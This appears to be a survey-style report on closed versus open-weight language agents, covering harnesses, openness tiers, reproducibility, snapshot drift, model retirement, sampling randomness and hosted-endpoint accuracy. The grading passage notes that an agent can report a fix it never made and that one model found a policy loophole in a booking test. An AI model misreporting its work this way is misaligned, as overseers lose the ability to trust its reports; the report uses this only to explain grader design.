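# Closed and Open Language Agents: Transparency, Reproducibility and What Open Release Enables for Research

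## The parts of a language agent and the degrees to which they are published

A language agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions through tools over many steps. An agent can return text, as a chatbot built on the same model would, but it can also open files, run commands or search the web, and then use the results in its next step. Companies sell agents for work such as programming and literature research, and researchers study what agents can do and why they fail.

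Some language agents are available only through the company that built them. Other developers have published the program, the model or the training data, and a few have published nearly everything. Since 2023 researchers have argued about how much openness matters for science. The argument gets confusing because an agent has several parts and "open" can refer to any of them.

### One task, step by step

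Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a small example that contains all the parts. The agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

The model produces the text. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually sit on a server behind an endpoint, a hosted service that runs the model and returns its output. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is an ordinary program around the model that sets what the model receives, which tools it can call and when it stops. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. It first assembles a prompt from general instructions, tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder, and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the endpoint, which returns either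 a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call.

For the login bug, the model's first reply would probably be a request to read the files that handle passwords. The model cannot open files itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the endpoint again. A request to edit a file might follow, then one to run the tests, and the harness would send the updated prompt after each.

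Because every request resends the history, the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that the endpoint can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, so the work of running the model, which takes more resources than sending the text, grows only linearly. A long run can still exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version.

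The environment consists of the files, the shell and anything else the tools can access. In *OpenAgents*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023) model the agent's interaction with it as a partially observable Markov decision process. A transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* maps the environment's state *s* and the agent's action *a* to a new state. The agent then observes only part of that state, such as the files it opened. A reward function *R*: *S* × *A* → [0, 1] scores the action taken in a given state. Xie and colleagues add that most language agents involve no further training and so usually don't use the reward.

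In a test, a grader is the code or model that determines whether a run succeeded. A run is one attempt at the task, and its trace is the record of model outputs, tool calls and results. Anthropic's grader for the login bug includes a test for an empty password, a test for a missing password, a check that the security log shows a blocked attempt, and a second model that rates the quality of the code. The agent's last message is not enough to grade a run, because an agent can report a fix it never made. Graders can also misjudge a run. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

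A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, and changing the harness can change the score a great deal. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in two harnesses on 45 tasks from *AstaBench*, a suite of more than 2,400 problems in scientific research. The tasks involve setting up and running code from research papers. GPT-5 scored 41% in a plain loop of the kind just described and under 4% in Smolagents Coder, a harness with its own tool interface. Bragg and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5 for the plain loop, but outsiders cannot check this.

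### Which parts developers publish

Developers can publish all, some or none of these parts, as four agents illustrate. Elicit is a commercial tool for searching and summarising scientific papers. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, noted on the day Codex CLI was released that it had an open-source Apache 2 licence, unlike Anthropic's rival product Claude Code. Smolagents Coder can run on Llama 4 Scout, whose weights Meta has published. Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Agent LUMOS*, released the research agent Lumos with its code, models and data.

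| Part | Elicit | Codex CLI with an OpenAI model | Smolagents Coder with Llama 4 Scout | Lumos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Secret | Public | Public | Public |
| Model weights | Secret | Secret | Public | Public |
| Tools | Secret | Public, except those that run on OpenAI's servers | Public | Public |
| Trace | Only what the web page displays | User has a copy, with the reasoning encrypted | Complete for whoever runs it | Complete for whoever runs it |
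| Training code and data | Secret | Secret | Secret | Public for the agent training, secret for the Llama 2 models underneath |

The table omits the grader because the grader belongs to whoever runs the test. A benchmark's makers can publish their grader even if the agent it scores is secret, and a company can publish an agent while keeping its own tests private.

A closed agent is one whose model people can use only through its developer's service, whether or not the harness code is public. An open-weight agent is one whose model weights anyone can download, though the training data and training code may be secret. A fully open agent is one whose developers have published the weights, the harness, the training code and the training data. Even Lumos is not fully open, because it is built on Llama 2, whose training data Meta never released.

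Bragg and colleagues needed finer distinctions for their leaderboard, and sort agents into four classes:

- Open-source, open-weight: the agent's code and the model's weights are both public. Smolagents Coder with Llama 4 Scout is here.
- Open-source, closed-weight: the code is public but depends on a proprietary model, which allows "partial reproducibility of the approach". Smolagents Coder with GPT-5 is here, and so are most of the agents that Bragg and colleagues built themselves.
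- Closed source with an API: the implementation is secret, but other programs can call the agent, so outsiders can check its results without being able to rebuild its method. FutureHouse's literature agent Falcon is an example.
- Closed, user interface only: outsiders get neither code nor programmatic access, as with Elicit.

This scheme distinguishes well between kinds of closed agent but is less useful for open ones. Bragg and colleagues credit the open-source, open-weight class with "full end-to-end reproducibility", which is reasonable for running the agent but wrong for building the model, because an agent can belong to this class without its model's training data being published.

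The Open Source AI Definition is a well-known standard for open AI systems. The Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the long-standing definition of open-source software, issued it in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer may keep the data private, a provision that critics still dispute.

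Few developers publish the data recipe that the definition asks for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found it in none of sixteen notable open releases. The exceptions are mostly research projects. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as models with public weights, data and recipe. It proposes a further tier, "fully auditable", for a model whose every training step an outsider can replay and check bit for bit. Its own example of such a model has about 1.6 billion parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards.

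### Two hard cases

Codex CLI is an open-source program, so anyone can read its instructions and tool definitions, change them and see what happens. But it is not an open agent when it runs with an OpenAI model. Bolin's account shows that the public part stops at OpenAI's server, which arranges the final prompt and writes the system message, the part with the highest priority. The model's reasoning comes back as an encrypted block with a readable summary. When Codex shortens a long history, the replacement also contains an encrypted item. A researcher who saves everything from the login task therefore still can't read parts of the trace.

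The same harness can also be part of an open-weight agent, because Codex can be set to use any endpoint that follows the same interface, including one that serves a downloaded model. Codex is open source, but readers cannot judge how open the whole agent is without knowing which model it uses. Pairing public code with closed models is an old practice in this field. The agents in *OpenAgents*, for example, were public code running on GPT-4 and Claude.

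Conversely, an open-weight model can run on somebody else's computers. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary workstation has. Many people therefore rent such models from a hosting company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of one host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens (word pieces) a day.

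An agent that runs this way is still an open-weight agent, because anyone with the hardware can download the weights and run them. But a researcher who rents it has only black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and read outputs but do nothing else. They also have to trust that the host serves the published model unaltered. Unlike with a closed agent, another team can later run the same weights elsewhere, provided that the original study recorded exactly which version it used. It seems best to describe the agent as "open-weight" and the study as "black-box".

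An agent built on a model whose weights are due to be released remains closed until the release happens. Moonshot, for example, unveiled K3 on July 17, 2026, and Krywko (2026) reported six days later, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that the company planned to release the weights by July 27.

### Who is closed and who is open in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are available only through services that their developers control. The main open-weight families, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, are Chinese, though Amazon's Ergo is a recent American addition. In Mozilla's September 1 snapshot of a general capability ranking, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

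Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when closed models first reached the scores that open-weight models reach now. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Cloutier and colleagues judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. However, 23 of the 30 deployed agents surveyed in the AI Agent Index are fully closed.

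### The charge of 2023

The gap was much wider when the dispute about agents began. Yin and colleagues opened their paper on Lumos by arguing that closed-source agents suffer from "a lack of affordability, transparency, and reproducibility", particularly on complex interactive tasks, and that relying heavily on them was bad for the growth of research. About a month earlier, Xie and colleagues had complained that OpenAI's secrecy about its agent products kept researchers from exploring, evaluating and improving them.

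Xie and colleagues objected to finished products that kept both the model and the harness secret. Yin and colleagues objected mostly to the use of closed models in other researchers' agents, whose designers had described their methods in papers but relied on GPT-4 or ChatGPT. Many of these agents would count as open-source, closed-weight in the terms of *AstaBench*.

It contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

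Yin and colleagues argued that closed models can be prohibitively expensive for agent research, pointing to web tasks, where the prompt has to include long stretches of HTML. Agents also tend to resend their history, which adds to the cost of long prompts. This argument depends on prices, which change. The cost of using a closed model should be compared with the full cost, including hardware, of an open agent that could answer the same research question.

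Yin and colleagues wrote that secrecy about closed models hinders scientific understanding of their architecture and of why they work. Researchers could test this by finding questions about an agent's behaviour that outsiders cannot answer from inputs, outputs and traces, then asking whether the weights or the training data would answer them.

They also held that closed models offer limited reproducibility and limited control over behaviour. Whether that is right depends on what has to be reproducible.

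Low cost, access to internals and checkable scores do not always occur together. A rented open-weight model may be cheap, yet the renter may have no access to its internals. An expensive closed agent may come with traces good enough for anyone to recheck its score.

### Repetition, reproduction and replication

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) acknowledged that scientific fields use "reproduced" and "replicated" in contradictory ways. Within computing, usage also changed in 2020, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of the two words (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). ACM awards badges to papers whose results have held up, so a "replicated" badge from before May 15, 2020 means what a "reproduced" badge means now, and vice versa. This report uses the newer definitions.

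Repetition is running the same system again. Suppose a team gives the login bug to an agent 20 times and the agent fixes it 15 times. If the true success rate is 75% and the runs are independent, the count in a new batch of 20 will have a standard deviation of about two, so 13 or 17 successes would be unsurprising. Anthropic makes the same point with a shorter series, noting that an agent with a 75% chance of success per run has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Repeating an agent experiment therefore normally gives a slightly different number, and a single run provides little information about the success rate.

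Reproduction is recomputing a result from the original materials, and for agents it can be done in two ways. The first is to apply the grader to the saved traces and final files and check that it gives the reported score, such as 15 out of 20. This requires no access to the model, so it works for closed agents if somebody kept the records. Bragg and colleagues stored the answers of the closed agents they tested for this purpose. The second is to produce new runs with the harness and the weights, which for a closed agent depends on the developer still offering the same model.

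A stricter version would involve rebuilding the model itself from its training data. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that even a developer who discloses everything that went into the model cannot guarantee that a rebuild will produce identical weights.

Replication is finding the same result with a new study. A second team would collect its own login bugs, write its own harness and graders, and see whether agents still fix most of the bugs. The National Academies' definition requires consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data, so the second team doesn't have to match the exact figure of 15 out of 20. Replication needs the least from the original developer, but a failed replication is the hardest to interpret because the bugs, the harness and the model may all differ from those in the first study.

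## Repeating a result obtained with a closed agent

When Yin and colleagues listed the faults of closed models in 2023, limited reproducibility was one of them. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other researchers should be able to check a scientific finding.
2. To check a finding about an agent, they need the same agent.
3. Nobody outside the company can hold a closed agent fixed, or count on getting it later.
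4. So nobody outside the company can check findings about closed agents.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Companies change and retire closed agents, and both practices are now well documented. But researchers can check many findings without the same agent, and some without any agent.

### Which findings depend on the model

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) classify research by what the researcher wants to infer. They then ask whether a closed model can support that inference, and find three obstacles.

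Michaelov and colleagues call the first the versioning problem. We can use a result to learn about a model only if the model's name still refers to the same thing next time. Companies update models without always announcing it, adapt them to individual users and eventually withdraw them. A company could largely solve this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances about both. The researchers knew of no company that did all of this.

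Users of a closed model are using a larger system that may include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search, an undisclosed method of choosing words, and sometimes several models. The credit assignment problem is that an outsider who sees a behaviour can't tell which component produced it.

The information restriction problem is that closed models usually return only text, while many tests need more than the text. In one example, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something. A researcher may want to know whether the model assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it would have written neither. That requires the model's probabilities for words it did not choose, which closed models rarely provide.

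Michaelov and colleagues summarise what follows for each research goal:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: showing that some system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Producing candidate solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, with the versioning problem dealt with | Yes |
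| Comparing models | Only in principle, with versioning and credit assignment dealt with | Yes |
| Explaining a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, with all three problems dealt with | Yes |
| Explaining it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

The top two rows are exceptions to the argument against closed agents. If a closed agent finds a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check the proof long after the company has withdrawn the model. If it repairs the login bug, anyone can run the tests on the repaired code. But an existence proof shows only that a system did something once. A paper that implies the system would do it again is making a general claim and needs evidence for that claim.

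Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on how AI products affect people. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, so a study of their harms or persuasiveness should usually examine the products themselves, even if the results soon go out of date.

For agents, the credit assignment problem is less serious than the table suggests. A company choosing a coding agent wants to know whether the product fixes bugs, and doesn't need to know how much the weights or the prompt contribute. Michaelov and colleagues allow for this kind of evaluation, provided that the versioning problem is solved. Credit assignment is still a problem when a paper attributes the score to the model, since the harness also affects it. GPT-5, for example, scored differently in two harnesses on *AstaBench*.

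The plain "yes" for evaluating open-weight models is also generous. Michaelov and colleagues themselves warn that a model may have seen the test questions in training, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

They advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and they say reviewers may reject a paper that fails to justify its inferences from a closed one. How strict to be about versioning should depend on how much closed agents change.

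### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code began reporting that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes to the product around the model.

One change concerned reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. When Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February, the default was high. On March 4 Anthropic lowered it to medium because long thinking could make the interface appear frozen. Users said they preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

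On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change to make sessions faster to resume after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, in version 2.1.101.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. In a later, broader set of tests, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, in version 2.1.116.

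Suppose five teams each tested Claude Code on a different date, using the version current at the time and its default settings, and each described the agent in its paper as "Opus 4.6".

| Date of the test | Default effort | Bug that drops earlier reasoning | Length limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | High | No | No |
| March 10 | Medium | No | No |
| March 30 | Medium | Yes, after an idle hour | No |
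| April 12 | High | Fixed | No |
| April 18 | High | Fixed | Yes |

Only the February 20 and April 12 configurations match, so the teams would have tested four different configurations under one label. A team that ran its test on March 10 and again on April 12 might have reported that the model had improved. A team that tested Opus 4.6 on March 10 and Opus 4.7 on April 18 would also have been comparing two effort levels and two system prompts.

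It is unclear how much any published score changed. The 3% figure comes from a single evaluation, and Anthropic reports only slightly worse results at medium effort in its own tests. The bug occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour, so it probably affected people who left sessions open much more than it affected automated benchmarks.

What a harness keeps in the prompt can greatly affect an agent's results. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortened old tool results as the context filled up and stepped in when work stalled. With a very small context window, the number of programming tasks the same model solved completely rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

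Two precautions would have prevented most of the problem. Claude Code sends the effort level as a parameter to Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to call the model, so a team that set it explicitly would have been unaffected by the changes of March 4 and April 7. A team that had also pinned the client, by installing a version from before March 26 and keeping it, should have avoided both the bug and the length limits, because Anthropic delivered the fixes in numbered releases. But pinning also preserves faults, and a team that pinned a version from April 1 would have had the bug throughout its study.

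Anthropic also reports that the three changes did not affect the API, so a team that called Opus 4.6 directly from its own harness would not have encountered them. A team that used the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, could have encountered them, because they affected the SDK too.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) recommends direct API calls for studies of model behaviour, based on traffic intercepted from several command-line clients. By default, the Claude client added a 17,766-character system prompt and 30 tool definitions to each question. When researchers study Claude Code as a product, that prompt is part of the subject. They can at least record it by intercepting the traffic, even when the client's source code is secret.

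Pinning also becomes impractical when a study has to include a new model. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in restricted environments, ran the Claude models on Claude Code 2.1.206, except for Opus 5, which came out after those runs and did not work with that version. Opus 5 ran on 2.1.220, and the published records note the exception.

Harnesses change quickly even when they are open source. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five of them averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then ran 35 successive releases of one, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 programming tasks. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, with no statistically significant increase in tasks solved. With an open-source harness, however, anyone can reinstall an old release and read exactly what changed.

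Outsiders had a harder time with Claude Code, but they could still observe changes in its behaviour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching before it acted towards editing straight away. This fits the causes that Anthropic later identified. Even with the source code, Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests, and it took more than a week to track down the reasoning bug.

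### Whether a dated model stays the same

Pinning the client does not prevent changes on the company's servers. The usual safeguard against these is a snapshot, a model version with a fixed name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, that the company promises not to change.

The concern dates from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they also measured how often a single version contradicted itself when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Because they compared different versions, their result is a reason to name the version in a paper, but it does not show that a named version changes.

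*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested that directly. Language models played an investor who reads a start-up pitch and decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each answer was a single line, so the study tested models without a harness.

Facchini sent 5,400 prompts to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and the same prompts a year later. Both times the model gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the difference shrank from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.37. A premium for French names fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. The 2025 records also lack the model label that the server returned, so the saved code is the only evidence of which model answered that year.

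The model looked much steadier over a short period. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second round, the university effect was 0.38. Facchini ran five models twice within those five weeks, and three showed no change that survived statistical correction. The clearest exception was Claude Fable 5.1, whose university effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports a more selective shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026. The effect of answer order roughly halved, while the effect of the verb in the question stayed the same to three decimal places. At low effort, the model used extended thinking on 59% of trials in June and none in August. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind a model name. The promise does not cover changes to the surrounding system that routes requests,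 applies safety filters and samples words, and Anthropic describes the resulting differences as minor.

The most dramatic report is less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a strong effect in eight runs with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May 2026, but an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs with the same protocol in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but the zeros could also mean that the model had started formatting its answers in a way the analysis code could not read.

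So snapshots seem to drift, mostly by modest amounts. Outsiders can't see when this happens, but they can measure the drift by resending a sample of the old prompts before they add new data. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* includes such a check for two other Claude models. After two to four weeks, they gave the same answer to 97.5% and 98.8% of the repeated prompts, which would be stable enough for many studies.

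### Retirement

A model's retirement is a harder limit on repeating a result than drift is. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and lists its retirement as no sooner than February 5, 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retirement and says that requests to a model will fail after its retirement date.

Facchini began with four models in September 2025. By June 2026, Google had shut down one and Mistral had retired another. Together AI, a hosting company, had removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used, though the weights are public and other hosts could still run them. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the fourth, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, on January 14, 2027.

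Facchini also read the policies and contracts of six companies, whose stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their policies called for six. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would remain available or unchanged.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) estimated how much research is affected when models are retired. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022, and human reviewers checked 50 of the extractions. The 50 most common models appeared 8,931 times in 5,242 papers, and 77.7% of these mentions were of commercial closed models.

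In 41.6% of all mentions, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out later.

These figures measure how many studies nobody will be able to rerun, not how many are wrong. Wolfrath and colleagues did not try to reproduce any results. They worked from abstracts, which often include only the name "GPT-4", so they had to assign one retirement date to several snapshots. They also treated open-weight models as permanent. That is roughly right, but a developer can remove files from the internet, and Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep their own copy where the licence allows it.

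### What happened when researchers tried

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce published results in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*. Of the language model papers they took from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences, 69 used OpenAI's services. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of those could be run. They ran each of the five up to 30 times, with a spending limit of $500 per study. They partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce the other three.

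Closed models explain little of the drop from 69 papers to five. The first 51 dropped out because their code or data was missing or visibly incomplete. Another 13 failed on closer inspection, mostly because of problems common in other software research, such as missing scripts, unspecified library versions, broken code and poor instructions, which access to OpenAI's weights would not have fixed. Retired models were a problem for five of the 18 papers inspected more closely, but Angermeir and colleagues still managed to run two of those five at least partly, and the other three each had at least one of the other problems.

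Closed models may matter more for the five studies that ran. In four of them, Angermeir and colleagues had to use a model version that may not have been the original, because the paper or its code did not specify a version or because a newer one had replaced it. One of these four studies had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages. In the new runs, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%. The model version could explain the gap, but so could an error in the original study, and the available materials are not enough to determine which.

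The best result came from a study of reading computer logs, and that study had specified its model version. Of its 32 values, 25 fell within the range of the new runs, and most of the others came close. But that is one study, and Angermeir and colleagues found no characteristic that reliably went with successful reproduction. Even ACM's badge for reusable materials was a poor guide, since about half of the papers with it no longer met its requirements a year later.

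In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in 640 papers and likewise found persistent gaps in code, documentation and version information. They too concluded that a badge often shows that materials exist but not that they work.

The five studies that Angermeir and colleagues ran dealt with tasks such as translating code and detecting vulnerabilities, and none involved a long run with many tool calls. An agent study has more to preserve, including the harness, the tools and the environment, so its results are probably harder to repeat unless its designers take more care.

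### Designing a study that outlasts its model

The simplest improvement is better records. Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist that covers whether a paper makes general claims about a model, whether readers can obtain the identical system, and whether the available information supports the claims. Readers cannot obtain the identical system for most closed models, so a paper that uses one of these has to justify its choice of model.

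*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, provides a good example of what to record. It lists the exact API name of every model, the dates of data collection, and the configuration used to run its open-weight model, Qwen3-32B. A record for an agent should also include the client version, the effort setting and the system prompt. These details can't make a retired model available again, but they would have distinguished the five hypothetical tests of Claude Code.

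Companies could also keep their old models, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of those it retires. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retirement limits research, and names Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, as the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. With the weights preserved, the company could rerun a disputed experiment or let someone else do so. But a promise to store the weights doesn't guarantee access to them, so a researcher planning a study today can't rely on having it.

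Researchers can make a closed agent's result easier to check later by also running an open-weight model with the same harness, tasks and grader. Suppose a study reports that a closed agent fixed 75% of a set of bugs and an open-weight agent fixed 50%. After the closed model is no longer available, a second team can still run the open-weight agent. If it again fixes about half, the harness, tasks and grader probably work as described, and the team can test newer models against the same baseline. If it fixes only 20%, something is wrong with the materials, and the 75% is doubtful too.

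The open-model baseline is only a partial remedy because it leaves the closed agent's own score unconfirmed, but it separates two explanations that Angermeir and colleagues often could not tell apart. They suggest comparisons with open models as a way to cope with the retirement of closed ones, though they did not test whether this helps. About half of the 85 papers in their full sample had no open model to compare.

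The other option is to test whether the finding holds for different agents. This is replication in the National Academies' sense, and it does not require the original agent. In all sixteen of Facchini's runs, which used ten models from five developers, the models favoured founders from elite universities. When Facchini gave six of the models six different pitches each, the effect appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who doubts the finding can now check it on models that did not exist when Facchini began.

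The size of the effect was less consistent, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across the sixteen runs. Its form could also change. DeepSeek's older model favored elite founders mostly by giving them larger sums, while its successor did so mostly by funding them more often.

Replication across models therefore suits general claims about language agents, such as that they do worse when a harness discards their earlier reasoning. It can't confirm that a particular agent scored 75%, that one company's product beat another's in March, or that an agent was safe enough for a hospital that used it last year. Once the company has retired the model, the records of the original runs are the only evidence left for checking these claims.

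## Why results with open agents also vary

Researchers who download an open-weight model and keep the files can go on using it after its developer has moved on, but they often won't get the same score every time. The agent picks its words partly at random, and computers round numbers differently depending on how they divide up the work. A copy run by a hosting provider may behave differently from the published model. Training the model again would also have produced slightly different weights.

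### Sampling

A language model computes a score *z* for every token it could produce next. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, that token is 2.7 times as likely at *T* = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so in theory no chance is left.

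In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much randomness affects agents' results. They paired each of three open-weight models with each of two harnesses and tested the six resulting agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose grader runs each project's tests. Each agent attempted every task ten times at the temperature its model's developers suggest and ten times at *T* = 0, for a total of 60,000 runs.

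The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical rounds. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for programming, solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks in the simpler harness, depending on the round. Most papers report a single round, so a paper could have reported any of these figures.

Averaging over 500 tasks hides much of the randomness. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so the outcome varied between attempts on 37.4% of the tasks.

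### Rounding

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable. The standard deviation of scores between rounds fell for none of the six and rose for four, although ten rounds are too few to be sure of a rise. The setting can also change how well an agent performs. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its suggested temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a researcher who chose zero for repeatability would have tested a much worse agent and still got varying scores.

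The remaining variation comes largely from rounding in arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result, and a language model computes enormous numbers of long sums. As Donaghy and colleagues explain, a graphics processor (GPU) may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. Bjarnason and colleagues also list batch size among the causes. A server processes several users' requests together, so other people's traffic can affect the last digits of the model's scores.

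These rounding differences are tiny, and usually the same token still ranks highest. When two tokens are almost tied, however, a rounding difference can change which one ranks highest. The model then conditions the rest of its output on different text.

Bjarnason and colleagues show this in a task from Django, a web framework. The agent had to make it possible to loop over the pages of a Paginator object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at *T* = 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

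People who run the weights themselves can reduce this variation because they control the hardware, the software and the batches. Hatta points to work on deterministic inference by Thinking Machines Lab and the SGLang project. Deterministic inference would help with debugging and with checking that a published trace came from a particular model, but it wouldn't help measure how good the agent is. If the failed Django run repeated exactly a thousand times, researchers would know no more about the success rate than after one run.

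### Hosted copies of the same model

Renting an open-weight model adds a source of variation that researchers cannot control. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 hosted endpoints for six open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, with copies the company runs itself. In November 2026, 24 of the endpoints scored significantly below the company's own copies.

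The index averages three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard reasoning questions and 25 questions about very long documents, each repeated between 3 and 25 times. If every endpoint had matched its reference, a test at the 95% level would have flagged two or three as worse by chance, so the 24 actually flagged are far too many to be luck. Some of the other 79 may also be worse than their references, because the interval around an endpoint's overall score averaged about ±4.3 points, too wide to rule out a loss that would matter in a close comparison.

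Hosts have commercial reasons to change how a model runs. They store each weight in fewer bits (quantization), write their own low-level code and limit the length of answers. They also sometimes introduce bugs. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, for two of the models in an earlier edition, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced only about half as many tokens as the reference, which suggests that these endpoints cut the model's reasoning short. Willison has observed that even knowing how far a host quantizes the weights may not be enough to predict how well the model will perform.

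Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes individual faults found by running several open-weight models through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others had lower length limits than they advertised. When requests for gpt-oss-120b went to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosts, the reasoning-effort setting was dropped. The model therefore performed the same at all three levels, and a researcher could have wrongly concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, so part of the gap between hosts reflects overloaded servers rather than worse copies of the model.

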